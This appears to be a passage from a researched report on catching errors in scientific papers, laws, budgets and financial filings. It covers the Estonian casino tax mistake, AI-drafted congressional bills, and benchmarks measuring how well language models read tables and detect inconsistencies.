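These rates are all per paper, and errors are much rarer per result. In psychology, 9.7 percent of p-values were inconsistent and 1.4 percent were on the wrong side of .05. A paper with many tests has more chances to contain an error. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, whose articles averaged 23 readable results, had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6 percent, but one of the lowest rates per p-value.

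Errors also seem to cluster within papers. The median psychology paper had 11 readable results. If each had an independent 9.7 percent chance of being wrong, about two thirds of such papers would contain an error, well above the half that Nuijten and colleagues found across all papers. One reason may be that authors repeat their mistakes. Jonathan Wren and Constantin Georgescu studied almost half a million ratios, such as odds ratios, in the abstracts of medical papers, and found that up to 7.5 percent did not fit the numbers reported with them. Wren told Retraction Watch, in *Will scientific error checkers become as ubiquitous as spell-checkers?*, that about 14 percent of the discrepancies seemed systematic. An author may not know how to do a calculation, or a spreadsheet may carry one mistake through a set of results.

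Some studies find lower rates. Nuijten and colleagues list earlier studies in which between 10 and 63 percent of articles contained an inconsistency. The study with the lowest figure covered two psychiatry journals and counted only exact p-values, not those given as "p < .05". Nuijten and colleagues themselves found no general increase in errors between 1985 and 2013, and the share of articles with a decision inconsistency fell slightly in most journals.

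### Whether the errors change conclusions

A decision inconsistency may be a typo that didn't affect the authors' reasoning. Etemady and Roettger checked this in a sample of 164 articles that contained one. They could tell how the authors had interpreted the result in 155 articles, and in 132 of those (85 percent) the conclusion fitted the printed p-value. In the other 23, the text agreed with the recalculated value, so the printed one was probably a typo. If the sample is typical, about one in ten of the linguistics papers that statcheck could read contains a claim based on a p-value that doesn't match the reported test result.

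That doesn't mean that one in ten has a wrong main conclusion, because the program can't distinguish a test of a paper's central hypothesis from a routine check, such as whether participants understood the instructions. The typo may also be in the test statistic. An author who types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 creates a decision inconsistency even though the p-value and the conclusion are right.

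The errors tend to favour significant results. In linguistics, 68 percent of the decision inconsistencies made an insignificant result look significant. In psychology, 1.56 percent of the p-values reported as significant were actually above .05, while 0.97 percent of those reported as insignificant were actually below it. Nuijten and colleagues suggest several causes. Some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, as about 20 percent of psychologists in one survey admitted to doing. Others may check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers whose mistakes happen to produce significant results. The data don't show which explanation is right, but most inconsistencies are probably accidents, since printing .37 instead of .38 benefits nobody.

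### Using the checks before and after publication

Authors can easily fix most of these errors if they learn of them before publication. The publisher PsychOpen runs statcheck on articles and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that had adopted the program with two similar journals that had not. Across more than 7,000 articles, both kinds of inconsistency fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. The researchers call this preliminary support, because the journals chose whether to adopt statcheck and may have changed in other ways too. The decline also doesn't show that errors statcheck can't detect became rarer.

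It is harder to know what to do with a flag after a paper has been published. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* reanalyzed a meta-analysis that combined the results of eight studies on whether people behave less ethically when their self-control is depleted. Removing the four studies in which statcheck or GRIM had found an inconsistency raised the estimated effect from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction. The new estimate isn't necessarily better. An inconsistency may be a harmless typo, and with so few studies, dropping half can change the result by chance. The reanalysis also took more manual work than expected, since statcheck doesn't show which study in a paper a flag belongs to, and someone has to decide which means are suitable for GRIM. Pleunes tried to automate GRIM with a language model in 2025, but the model missed many of the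 impossible means, partly because it often couldn't tell whether the test applied.

Another approach is to start with the papers whose errors could do the most harm. In June 2025 the Center for Scientific Integrity (2025) announced the Medical Evidence Project, which looks for unreliable papers that influence medical guidelines or standard treatments, whether they are unreliable through fraud or by mistake. Heathers directs the project, which has $900,000 over two years from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

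Its first tool is GRIM-U, which Heathers and David Robert Grimes described in 2026. It checks for impossible p-values in Mann-Whitney U tests, which medical researchers use to compare two groups. These tests use the order of the measurements instead of their size, so a small study can produce only a few p-values. With three animals in each group and no ties, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the groups. An exact two-sided test can then give only p-values of .10, .20, .40, .70 or 1, so a reported p-value of .01 would be wrong.

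The project used GRIM-U to examine a short paper on a surgical device that a surgeon had developed with colleagues. Retraction Watch, which the same centre publishes, reported that the device had apparently been tested on only six rats and no people, and that the data were internally inconsistent.

Visible results were still limited a year after the launch, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications*. Alice Dreger, the project's editor, said the plan for the first year had been to build a system for choosing which papers to analyse in depth. She said the tools were hard to build because the law restricts automatic collection of information from papers and because it is difficult to tune the code to avoid false positives.

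## Errors in bills, laws and budget documents

Formulas connect fewer of the numbers in laws than in scientific papers, and a law can contain an expensive mistake even if every number in it is right. In December 2025 the Estonian parliament, the Riigikogu, voted to lower the tax on online gambling and accidentally stopped taxing online casinos.

### How Estonia exempted its online casinos

Estonia was taxing remote gambling at 6 percent of the money operators kept after paying out prizes, and the rate was due to rise to 7 percent in 2026. A bill from Tanel Tein, a member of parliament, would instead lower it by half a percentage point a year, to 4 percent in 2029. Gaming Intelligence reported that the bill passed by 51 votes to 31.

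Section 1 of the Riigikogu's *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) lists what the state taxes, and section 6 sets the rates. Clause 5 of section 1 covers remote games of both chance and skill, so section 6 only had to apply the 2026 rate of 5.5 percent to that clause. But parliament passed a version that applied the rate only to games of skill, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*. Casino games such as roulette are games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax on them from 1 January 2026.

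According to Tein, quoted in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, the term "skill games" entered the bill through a finance ministry comment in September 2025, was removed by a correction in November, and returned in the version for the second reading. Tein blamed ministry officials. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament and said that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval, which made such mistakes more likely. Parliament's administration later dismissed an adviser with over three decades of service, who planned to challenge the decision in court, according to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026).

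Some accounts describe the mistake as a missing term and others as an extra one. Both are right, because the clause would have worked if it had named both kinds of game or neither. Parliament chose to delete "game of skill" (IMGL Magazine, 2026).

Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the committee that had handled the bill, made the error public in January when he told the public broadcaster ERR about it, according to SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026). Parliament passed the correction on 10 February, and it took effect on 1 March. The correction was not retrospective, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole*, so casinos did not owe the tax for January and February.

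### What the mistake cost

Published figures for the loss range from €2 million to $28 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The finance ministry's estimates are in ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| €2 million | Average remote gambling tax in a month |
| €4 million | Tax not charged in January and February 2026 |
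| €24 million, or about $28 million | Twelve months at €2 million |
| €27 million | Remote gambling tax that the budget assumed for all of 2026 |

The headline figure of $28 million is roughly what the state would have lost if nobody had corrected the law all year. The best estimate of the tax it actually failed to charge is €4 million, which is approximate because it relies on an average from earlier months.

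The state got some of the money back by inviting operators to donate what they would have owed. They paid about €815,000 for January and €1.12 million for February, according to ERR News' *Estonia's online gambling tax cut fails to lure new operators*. That comes to €1.94 million, a little under half of the €4 million.

According to SBC News (2026), the prime minister said in August that the government had already compensated for the missing culture funding. Much of the money for culture comes from gambling tax. A supplementary budget passed the operators' payments on to the Cultural Endowment, a public fund for culture and sport, and covered a remaining shortfall of €220,000. This protected the fund but didn't recover the other €2 million or so from the casinos.

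### A checker built in a day

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, saw the news and wondered whether AI would have caught the error. He gave the existing law and the amendment to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article based on his account. (The article also describes the bill as a tax rise, when it was a cut.)

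This is encouraging, but it is one test on one error, run by someone who knew the error was there. Ilves didn't specify which model versions he used or report how many false alarms the same question would produce on bills without mistakes.

Ilves then built Apsakaleidja, a tool that checks every draft bill submitted to parliament. It downloads the drafts from parliament's open data and has a language model look for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences. Building it took him three or four hours with Lovable, a service that writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. Prime Minister Kristen Michal shared the tool on social media within two hours of its release. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Michal says he encouraged parliament to consider using AI tools to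 avoid errors. Ilves built the tool after the casino error was discovered, although the article gives the impression that the tool discovered it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the tool's accuracy. Officials told Ilves they had used it to find and correct slips in bills they were working on, which suggests some of its flags are useful. But there is no count of those slips, the errors it missed or its false alarms. Ilves called it a rough beta and admitted that some of the problems it rated as high risk were "very pedantic".

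Its main limitation is that it reads only the draft bills, whereas Claude and Gemini also had the existing law. It might still have caught the casino error, because the bill's provisions for later years, unlike those for 2026, covered games of chance. But a law that taxes only games of skill in 2026 and all games from 2027 doesn't contradict itself, and a checker couldn't tell from the bill alone whether Parliament meant to give casinos a year's relief.

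Despite the lack of test results, Ilves has led the adoption of AI in the public sector since October 2026 on the council of Eesti.ai, Estonia's national AI programme (Деловые ведомости, *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии*, 2026).

### What a checker of laws has to read

A bill that amends a law is often a list of instructions to replace one phrase with another, so a checker first has to work out how the amended law would read. The US House of Representatives uses software called the Comparative Print Suite to show how a bill would change the US Code, the compilation of federal laws. The software returns an error instead of guessing if it can't place a change with confidence, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The software makes the amended text easier to check, but a person still has to notice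 if the text doesn't do what the legislature wanted.

A checker may need other laws as well as the amended one. For example, Estonia's Gambling Tax Act relies on a separate law, the Gambling Act, to define the types of gambling. A checker with only the tax law can detect that casinos are missing from a clause if it already knows that roulette is a game of chance, but it would need the Gambling Act for a less familiar game.

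A checker also needs the version of the law that applied in the period it is checking. The December amendment took effect in stages, at the start of each year from 2026 to 2029, and the correction came into force between the first two stages. The official text now in force is valid from 1 March to 31 December 2026. A checker that used it to review a casino's tax return for January would wrongly report that the casino owed 5.5 percent.

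If the taxes on remote gambling and certain other kinds of gambling bring in more than €27 million in a year, the Act divides the excess differently. The state budget gets 8 percent and the Cultural Endowment gets 92 percent, in portions of 12 and 80 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent. Within the 12 percent portion, the Act reserves 60.6 percent for cultural buildings and 2 percent for lecturers' creative work. These add up to only 62.6 percent, which isn't an error because the Act doesn't earmark the rest. A rule requiring every set of shares to total 100 percent would wrongly flag this portion, and it would not have flagged the clause that exempted the casinos.

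Earlier drafts might have been the most useful documents. If Tein's account is right, ordinary text-comparison software would have shown that "skill games" had reappeared after the November correction. It would also have shown every intended change, so someone would still have had to pick out the unintended one.

Some parliaments are giving AI systems access to more of this material. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, has an internal tool that can consult its legislative database and the official gazette, where the country publishes its laws, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Estonian Parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools*. The guide dates the project to 2025, so staff may already have had the tool when the gambling bill passed, but there is no sign that anyone used it to check the bill. Stokel-Walker reports that Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that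 checks bills against drafting standards. Such a check could miss a well-drafted clause that taxes the wrong games.

### Budgets and cost estimates

A budget summary often leaves out some of the figures behind its totals, which makes the totals hard to check. When the Riigikogu announced its supplementary budget for 2026, it said that state revenue would fall by €24 million. The two changes it described were a loss of €36 million from a cancelled fuel tax increase and a gain of €20 million in dividends from the state forestry company, which together reduce revenue by €16 million. The announcement doesn't claim to list every change, so the other €8 million probably comes from smaller items, but a checker would need the full budget tables to be sure.

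The €24 million also equals a year of lost gambling tax at €2 million a month. The two figures are unrelated, but a checker that matched numbers by size could easily connect them.

Cost estimates are even harder to check, because they depend on facts that the document may not give. The same budget raised a monthly allowance for the children of single parents from €80 to €100 from September, at a cost of about €600,000 in 2026. An extra €20 for four months is €80 per child, so the estimate implies about 7,500 children. Checking that number would require looking up how many children receive the allowance.

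A reader could also have found the casino error by comparing two documents. The original 2026 budget assumed €27 million in remote gambling tax, while the amended law exempted the casinos that were supposed to pay much of it. Each document could have passed a check on its own.

### Why there is no general error rate

There is no established figure for errors in laws and budgets comparable to the 3 percent of US companies that withdraw their accounts in a year. Allar Jõks, a lawyer and former Estonian chancellor of justice, called the casino mishap evidence of a systemic error in legislative drafting (ERR News, 2026). He may be right, but one case can't show how common such errors are.

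Governments publish corrections to their laws. Britain issues new regulations to correct faulty ones, the European Union publishes corrigenda (official corrections), and the US Congress sometimes passes technical corrections acts. Counting these corrections would not give an error rate because, like restatements, they cover only mistakes that someone noticed. Some fix misspellings and others fix serious errors, and a single act of Congress can correct many provisions at once.

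Many corrections are also hard to recognise. The official text of the Gambling Tax Act lists twelve laws that have amended it since 2009. It lists the correction of February 2026 by date and publication number, like any ordinary change of policy. Anyone counting errors would have to read each amendment and find out why parliament passed it. The correction of November 2025 isn't on the list because the bill was still a draft.

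People may also disagree about whether something is an error. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) recalls that a "single typo" nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform. The law offered tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State", and opponents argued that this phrase should be read literally, which would exclude people in states that relied on the federal exchange. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people in those states could have the credits too, but a researcher counting errors before the ruling would have had to decide whether the phrase was one.

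The format of the documents also makes them harder to audit. Estonia's open data gave Ilves the text of every draft bill, but the text alone doesn't identify which numbers are rates, which are thresholds and when each applies. XBRL tags can supply this kind of information for figures in company filings. Language models have been tested on municipal bond disclosures, whose tables resemble those in budgets, but the tests rely mainly on planted errors and so provide little evidence of how well the models would find real ones.

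### AI-drafted bills in Congress

While some governments consider using AI to check bills, people are already using it to write them. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were drafting legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel were struggling to correct the results. The reporter interviewed eight officials with present or past ties to the office, according to The Next Web. Someone who had advised the office on AI told him that its lawyers spent longer fixing AI-written bills than it would have taken to write them from scratch.

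Some of the errors resemble the Estonian one. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The same $1,000 in a bill generally saves a taxpayer up to $1,000 as a credit, but only $220 as a deduction for someone taxed at 22 percent. Another source described bills that define "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. The drafts also cite existing laws incorrectly.

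Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* says that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply. If so, the people who best know what a bill is meant to do may be less able to spot a clause that does something else.

The report is good evidence that these errors occur, but it doesn't show how often. Several of its sources were anonymous, and none gave an error rate for AI-written drafts or compared those drafts with ones that outsiders wrote without AI. Warren Burke, the current head of the office, told Congress in March 2026 that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* lists the case as an AI incident, but its AI-generated summary is based on press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

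Requests rose by only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months of this Congress, to 23,239 from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one, so the totals don't show a surge caused by AI either. Politico cited a 72 percent rise, but that covered only the first 60 days, when requests rose to 5,623 from 3,271. If both counts were made in the same way, the office received about 6 percent fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the same months of the previous Congress. Any extra burden from AI since then has probably come from the time each draft takes.

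The office already had little time to spare. It prepared 30,494 bills in the previous two-year Congress, nearly 400 for each of the 78 lawyers it had in 2025, and 58 percent of its lawyers have less than ten years' service. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on, though staff who use AI tend not to talk about it. A group within the office is evaluating Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, for work such as legal research. If the office also used a language model to check AI-written drafts, the checker might miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

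## Reading figures correctly and comparing them with outside records

Checking an enrolment table, a p-value or a tax clause only works if the checker has read the right numbers. A language model has to find them on the page, and it may take one from the wrong column or miss a note that amounts are in millions. Once the model has the right number, it can also compare that number with an outside source, which could reveal an error even when the figure is consistent with everything around it.

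### How a misread figure misleads a checker

A figure in a company report means little without its unit, scale, sign and period. In a recent quarterly report from Bank of America, the line for the net change in derivatives contains four figures in millions of dollars: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. Brackets mark negative amounts. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, for the change in the first nine months of 2025. The right answer was 3,145, but the model gave −2,874, which is probably the figure for the same months of 2026.

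Suppose the bank had also correctly stated the 2025 change in a paragraph as $3,145 million. A checker that misread the table in this way would wrongly flag the paragraph. If the paragraph instead wrongly gave the change as −$2,874 million, it would match the checker's misreading of the table, and the checker would miss the error.

Some companies put tables into PDFs as scans or other images, so software has to recognise the characters and reconstruct the rows and columns before a model can use them. *The Silent Failures in Financial Document Extraction*, from Pulse, which sells extraction software, warns that this step causes accuracy problems of its own. Misreading one 2 as an 8 could produce a $6 million discrepancy like the one in the municipality's free cash, even if the printed figures agreed.

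### Plain text, HTML and XBRL

Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos measured how often a model misreads company figures in *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* (2025). They asked the model for 26 measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense, from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The model received the data as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. The overall error rates below are from Lugo, and the breakdown is from a summary by Markelevich (2025).

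| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Errors of scale | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All other errors (by subtraction) | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

A model makes a scale error when, for example, it reads $5 million as $5. In text and HTML, the model has to connect each figure with a note such as "in thousands", while XBRL stores the full dollar amount. Without scale errors, accuracy is almost the same across the three formats, so XBRL's overall advantage seems to come mainly from preventing these errors.

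In the notes, however, the error rate with XBRL was only about a quarter of the rate with the other formats. The overall rates are close to those for the main statements, so the notes probably supplied only about a tenth of the figures. For a checker that looks for slips in footnote tables, error rates will probably be closer to those for the notes.

Lugo reports that invented figures stayed under 2 percent when the model was given the filing. The model more often took a real number from the wrong line or gave it the wrong scale, and it made more mistakes with large and complex companies.

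Neither Lugo nor Markelevich names the model version or says exactly what counted as an error. Markelevich says the team used commercial databases. If these supplied the correct answers, some apparent errors may be differences of definition, since such databases often adjust figures to make companies comparable. The team later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Error rates may therefore not fall with every new model, though this was only one upgrade.

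A model can also misread XBRL. Each XBRL figure has a context, which records its period and sometimes the part of the business it covers. In an example from FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics*, a model calculating Coca-Cola's return on assets for 2023 chose the wrong context and got the wrong asset values. A model can also choose tags inconsistently. XBRL has several tags for revenue, and XBRL International published an account by a user who asked a model the same question about rising revenue and got five different results because it kept choosing different tags. SEC staff describe newer tools that keep XBRL data in a database and fetch only the data needed to answer a question. These should reduce the searching, but someone still has to specify which revenue they mean.

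### Slips in reading tables

Models also misread simple tables whose structure they understand. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call these slips data referencing errors. The model either cites something that doesn't match the table or leaves out a part it needs. In one of their examples, a model counting festivals in October missed the row for 23 October. A checker that skipped a row while adding up a column would report a correct total as wrong.

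The researchers tested nine models, which they describe as having between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On general questions about tables, the share of responses with at least one of these errors ranged from 5.71 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 46.48 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the share was 14.04 percent on these questions and 33.57 percent on questions about company reports. Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything lowered its rate on the general questions only to 12.50 percent. These rates are estimates because another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified the errors. Its judgements were 92.67 percent accurate in a manual check.

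On the company reports, 57 percent of Qwen3-8B's responses with a misreading still ended with the right answer. On SciTab, a test in which a model decides whether a table supports a scientific claim, Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict 77.53 percent of the time overall and in 66 percent of its responses with a misreading. An auditor who sent a company the model's explanation could therefore be right that a figure was wrong but quote the wrong evidence.

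Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to detect these errors in other models' responses. Training raised its F1 score from 69.51 to 78.16 percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Half of the passages in this test contained an error, so if precision and recall were both 78 percent, the model would have flagged 22 percent of the correct passages. At the same rates, if only one passage in ten contained an error, about 28 percent of the model's flags would be right.

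The small detector still helped when the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the flagged passages. The share of responses with an error fell from 14.04 to 10.08 percent on the general tables, but only from 33.57 to 31.21 percent on the company reports. The improvement suggests that, after making an error, the same model can often read the table correctly on another attempt.

### Asking for a quote

A checker can also require the model to quote the line where it found a number. Nandula tried this with ten small models and 1,000 questions about 90 filings, nearly all from 2026. A program checked that the quoted text was on the page and contained the number. Of the questions answerable from the pages provided, Qwen3.5-9B answered 82.7 percent correctly with a valid quote. The weakest model, OLMo-3-7B, did so for 17.1 percent.

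Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers still passed the check. In 57 percent of them the scale or unit was wrong, and in 30 percent the model found the right line but took the figure for another period or column. The Bank of America answer passed because −2,874 is in the line the model quoted.

Giving the models a second attempt after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For four models it significantly increased them, since a model could pass the check by finding a line that contained its wrong number. Letting models reason at length before answering worked better, and for gpt-oss-20b it halved the wrong answers that passed, from 112 to 56 per thousand questions. Nandula suggests also requiring the column heading and the note about units, which could have exposed the Bank of America mistake.

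### From lookups to calculations

Checking a number often requires a calculation as well as a lookup. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) hid numbers in the sections of annual reports where managers discuss their results, and asked models to work them out from the tables and nearby sentences. A consistency checker does much the same when it works out what a number should be before comparing it with the printed one. The results below are for 300 numbers that financial experts had classified by difficulty.

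| What the answer requires | Numbers tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one cell | 212 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Comparing one measure across periods or categories | 58 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| Combining two measures | 22 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Combining three or more measures, or several steps | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The striking result in the last row comes from only eight numbers. A larger set, drawn from 453 companies, had ten of these harder calculations. Gemini got nine right, Claude eight and GPT-4.1 three. The researchers' warning that the best models fail on 10 to 20 percent of the most complex calculations is therefore based on three wrong answers. In the larger set, Gemini did better at combining two measures (96.3 percent) than at simple lookups (91.8 percent). The researchers kept a number in this set only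 if the same three models agreed that it was answerable, which may have removed some hard cases.

Claude's printed scores for the larger set are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy is 95.6 percent, but its scores on the four types of question (97.0, 82.6, 94.1 and 80.0 percent) can't average more than about 93 percent when weighted by the number of questions. At least one of the five figures must be wrong.

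In one example of a hard calculation, a property fund bought 90 percent of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the models had to work out what the fund paid for its stake. A table listed an 18.1 percent share of the centre's mortgage as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was about $39.8 million. Subtracting this from the purchase price leaves about $22.3 million, and 90 percent of that is about $20.1 million, which matches the report's figure of $20.2 million after allowing for rounding. Gemini used this method. GPT-4.1 and Claude ignored the mortgage and took 90 percent of $62.1 million, which is $55.9 million, so as checkers they would have flagged a correct figure.

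Running code can prevent arithmetic errors, but here it would have produced the same $55.9 million because the inputs to the multiplication were wrong. Scale errors also mattered more than arithmetic errors for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Without the scale errors, its accuracy would have risen from 37.0 to 57.7 percent.

### Checking a claim against outside records

Models can sometimes recognise a wrong number without outside records. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, altered numbers in short passages and asked models to identify the errors. If Mozart's dates become 1756–1691, anyone can see the mistake, but only someone who knows that he died in 1791 can spot the error in 1756–1801. Human annotators judged about 30 percent of the planted errors impossible to recognise. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 flagged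 correct numbers as errors more often than people did. Newer models may have learned more facts, but their training can't include results that a company published afterwards.

It can look them up instead. Take the claim that Coca-Cola's total assets grew by more than 5 percent in 2023. A checker could proceed as follows:

1. Split the claim into its parts: the company, the measure (total assets), the period (from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023) and the threshold (more than 5 percent).
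2. Find the data. Coca-Cola reported assets of $92,763 million for 2022 and $97,703 million for 2023.
3. Compute the growth. The increase of $4,940 million is 5.3 percent of the 2022 figure.
4. Compare the result with the claim. Since 5.3 is more than 5, the claim is correct.

Finding the data is often the hardest part. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) analysed 20,682 failures by twenty models and attributed about 49 percent to missing or incomplete information, 45 percent to poor comprehension and 9 percent to invented information, with some overlap. In a September 2025 test by Hudson Labs, GPT-5 answered 17 of 25 questions about several financial periods completely and correctly when the prompt specified which sources to use, but only one when it did not. Hudson Labs sells a competing product and the test was small, but chance is unlikely to explain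 so large a difference.

A checker can use the right source but the wrong period. Many companies have financial years that don't match the calendar, so their 2025 results may cover part of 2024. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* reports that, on 170 such companies, Claude scored 88.2 percent with access to a commercial database, and the next best general model scored about 42.4 percent. Daloopa sells the database, so the comparison favours its own product.

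A checker may also have to calculate the figure for the period a claim covers. Suppose a company reports revenue of 70 million for the first half of 2025, 110 million for all of 2024 and 50 million for the first half of 2024. Its revenue for the latest twelve months is 70 + 110 − 50, or 130 million. A checker that compared a claim of 130 million with the 110 million for 2024 would wrongly reject it.

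In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger and more recent models on such calculations. They gave the models full financial statements and asked them to produce either one figure or a whole table, with or without the formulas.

| Model | One figure, formula given | One figure, no formula | Table, formulas given | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
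| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

The table scores understate how accurately the models read individual figures, because a table counted as correct only if every figure in it was. With about eight figures per table, and assuming independent errors, 38.2 percent would mean that Gemini got about 88 percent of the individual figures right. Experts had checked and corrected the reference answers used for these scores. On a separate set of development questions, for which the paper describes no such check, Gemini got only 26.6 percent of tables right even with the formulas. Mistakes in the automatically generated answers may explain part of that gap. Neither this study nor FAITH compares the same models with and without code tools, so it is unclear how much such tools would help.

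The difference formulas made shows how much definitions matter. One of the measures, invested capital, excludes debts that don't bear interest, but a balance sheet doesn't label those debts. Under Chinese accounting conventions, notes payable are usually excluded, although their name makes them sound like loans. Return on assets can also be defined in more than one way. Dividing Coca-Cola's 2023 profit by its year-end assets gives a return about 2.5 percent lower than dividing it by the average of its assets at the end of 2022 and 2023. A checker that assumed the wrong definition could flag a correct ratio as an error.

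Recording each step makes these failures easier to trace. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on SEC filings, sorts errors into types, including using the wrong period, measure or company. *FinAuditing* (2025) asks a model for both the value a filing reports and the value the filing should report, and counts reading errors separately. A reviewer who sees both values can check whether the model read the filing correctly before deciding whether the company made a mistake.

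Records also change after someone has quoted them. Suppose an analyst correctly quotes revenue of $500 million from a company's 2024 report, and a "little r" restatement in the 2025 report corrects the figure to $490 million. A checker that used only the newer report would flag the analyst's number as a mistake. To tell an outdated figure from a copying error, the checker needs both reports and the date of the analyst's claim.

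## Benchmarks for finding inconsistencies in long documents

A question about total assets specifies which figure to find, but a person checking a whole filing doesn't know in advance which numbers to compare, because any of them could conflict with any other. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the document's length. A document with 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 pairs, and one with 2,000 has about 2 million. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) identifies this growth as one of the two main obstacles to checking figures across tables, along with working out what each number means.

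Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of documents with known errors. The scores depend heavily on where the errors came from. GPT-5 found 64 percent of the errors that experts inserted into one set of documents, but only 7 percent of the errors that analysts had come across in real financial reports.

### How FIND tests a model

Both figures come from the research on FIND, the collection that includes the school enrolment table. Lovering and colleagues released it in December 2025 and published it at a conference in July 2026. It has 375 test documents and 125 for developing methods. The test documents come in equal numbers from five sources: US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, S&P reports on upcoming bond sales, companies' quarterly reports, municipal bond disclosures, and old nonfiction books. Half of them are longer than about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments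 a model reads), or roughly 60 pages.

Financial experts planted one error in each document. Of the 375 errors, 204 are numerical, such as a wrong sum, 108 are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table, and 63 are conflicts of meaning. In one of these conflicts, a company lists revenue it expects to recognise more than a year later as a short-term liability. Creating and reviewing each error took two hours on average.

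The test then works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a document and ask it to list every inconsistency.
2. For each one, the model quotes the conflicting passages and explains the conflict.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares each item on the list with the expert's description of the planted error.
4. If any item matches, the model has found the error. Its score is the share of documents in which it did so.

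The request is open-ended because a model allowed only one answer might name a natural error, one already in the document before any were planted, and appear to have failed. But the score ignores false alarms, so a longer list can only help. Even so, models that raised more flags did not always find more of the planted errors. Google's Gemma 3 27B raised 4.7 flags per document and found 23 percent of them, while GPT-5 raised 3.2 and found 64 percent.

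Using a model as the judge seems to have worked well here. GPT-4.1's verdicts on 200 responses agreed almost perfectly with people's, with a kappa of 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The researchers work for Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, which publishes many such documents and pays people to check them. S&P Global would benefit if AI could do more of that checking, and Kensho suggests that S&P Global's data could help correct the errors that models find. But the models tested belong to other companies, and the paper reports the unflattering results in full.

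### Scores by document type and length

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best in the original paper. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) added scores for two newer models.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
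| S&P presale reports | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
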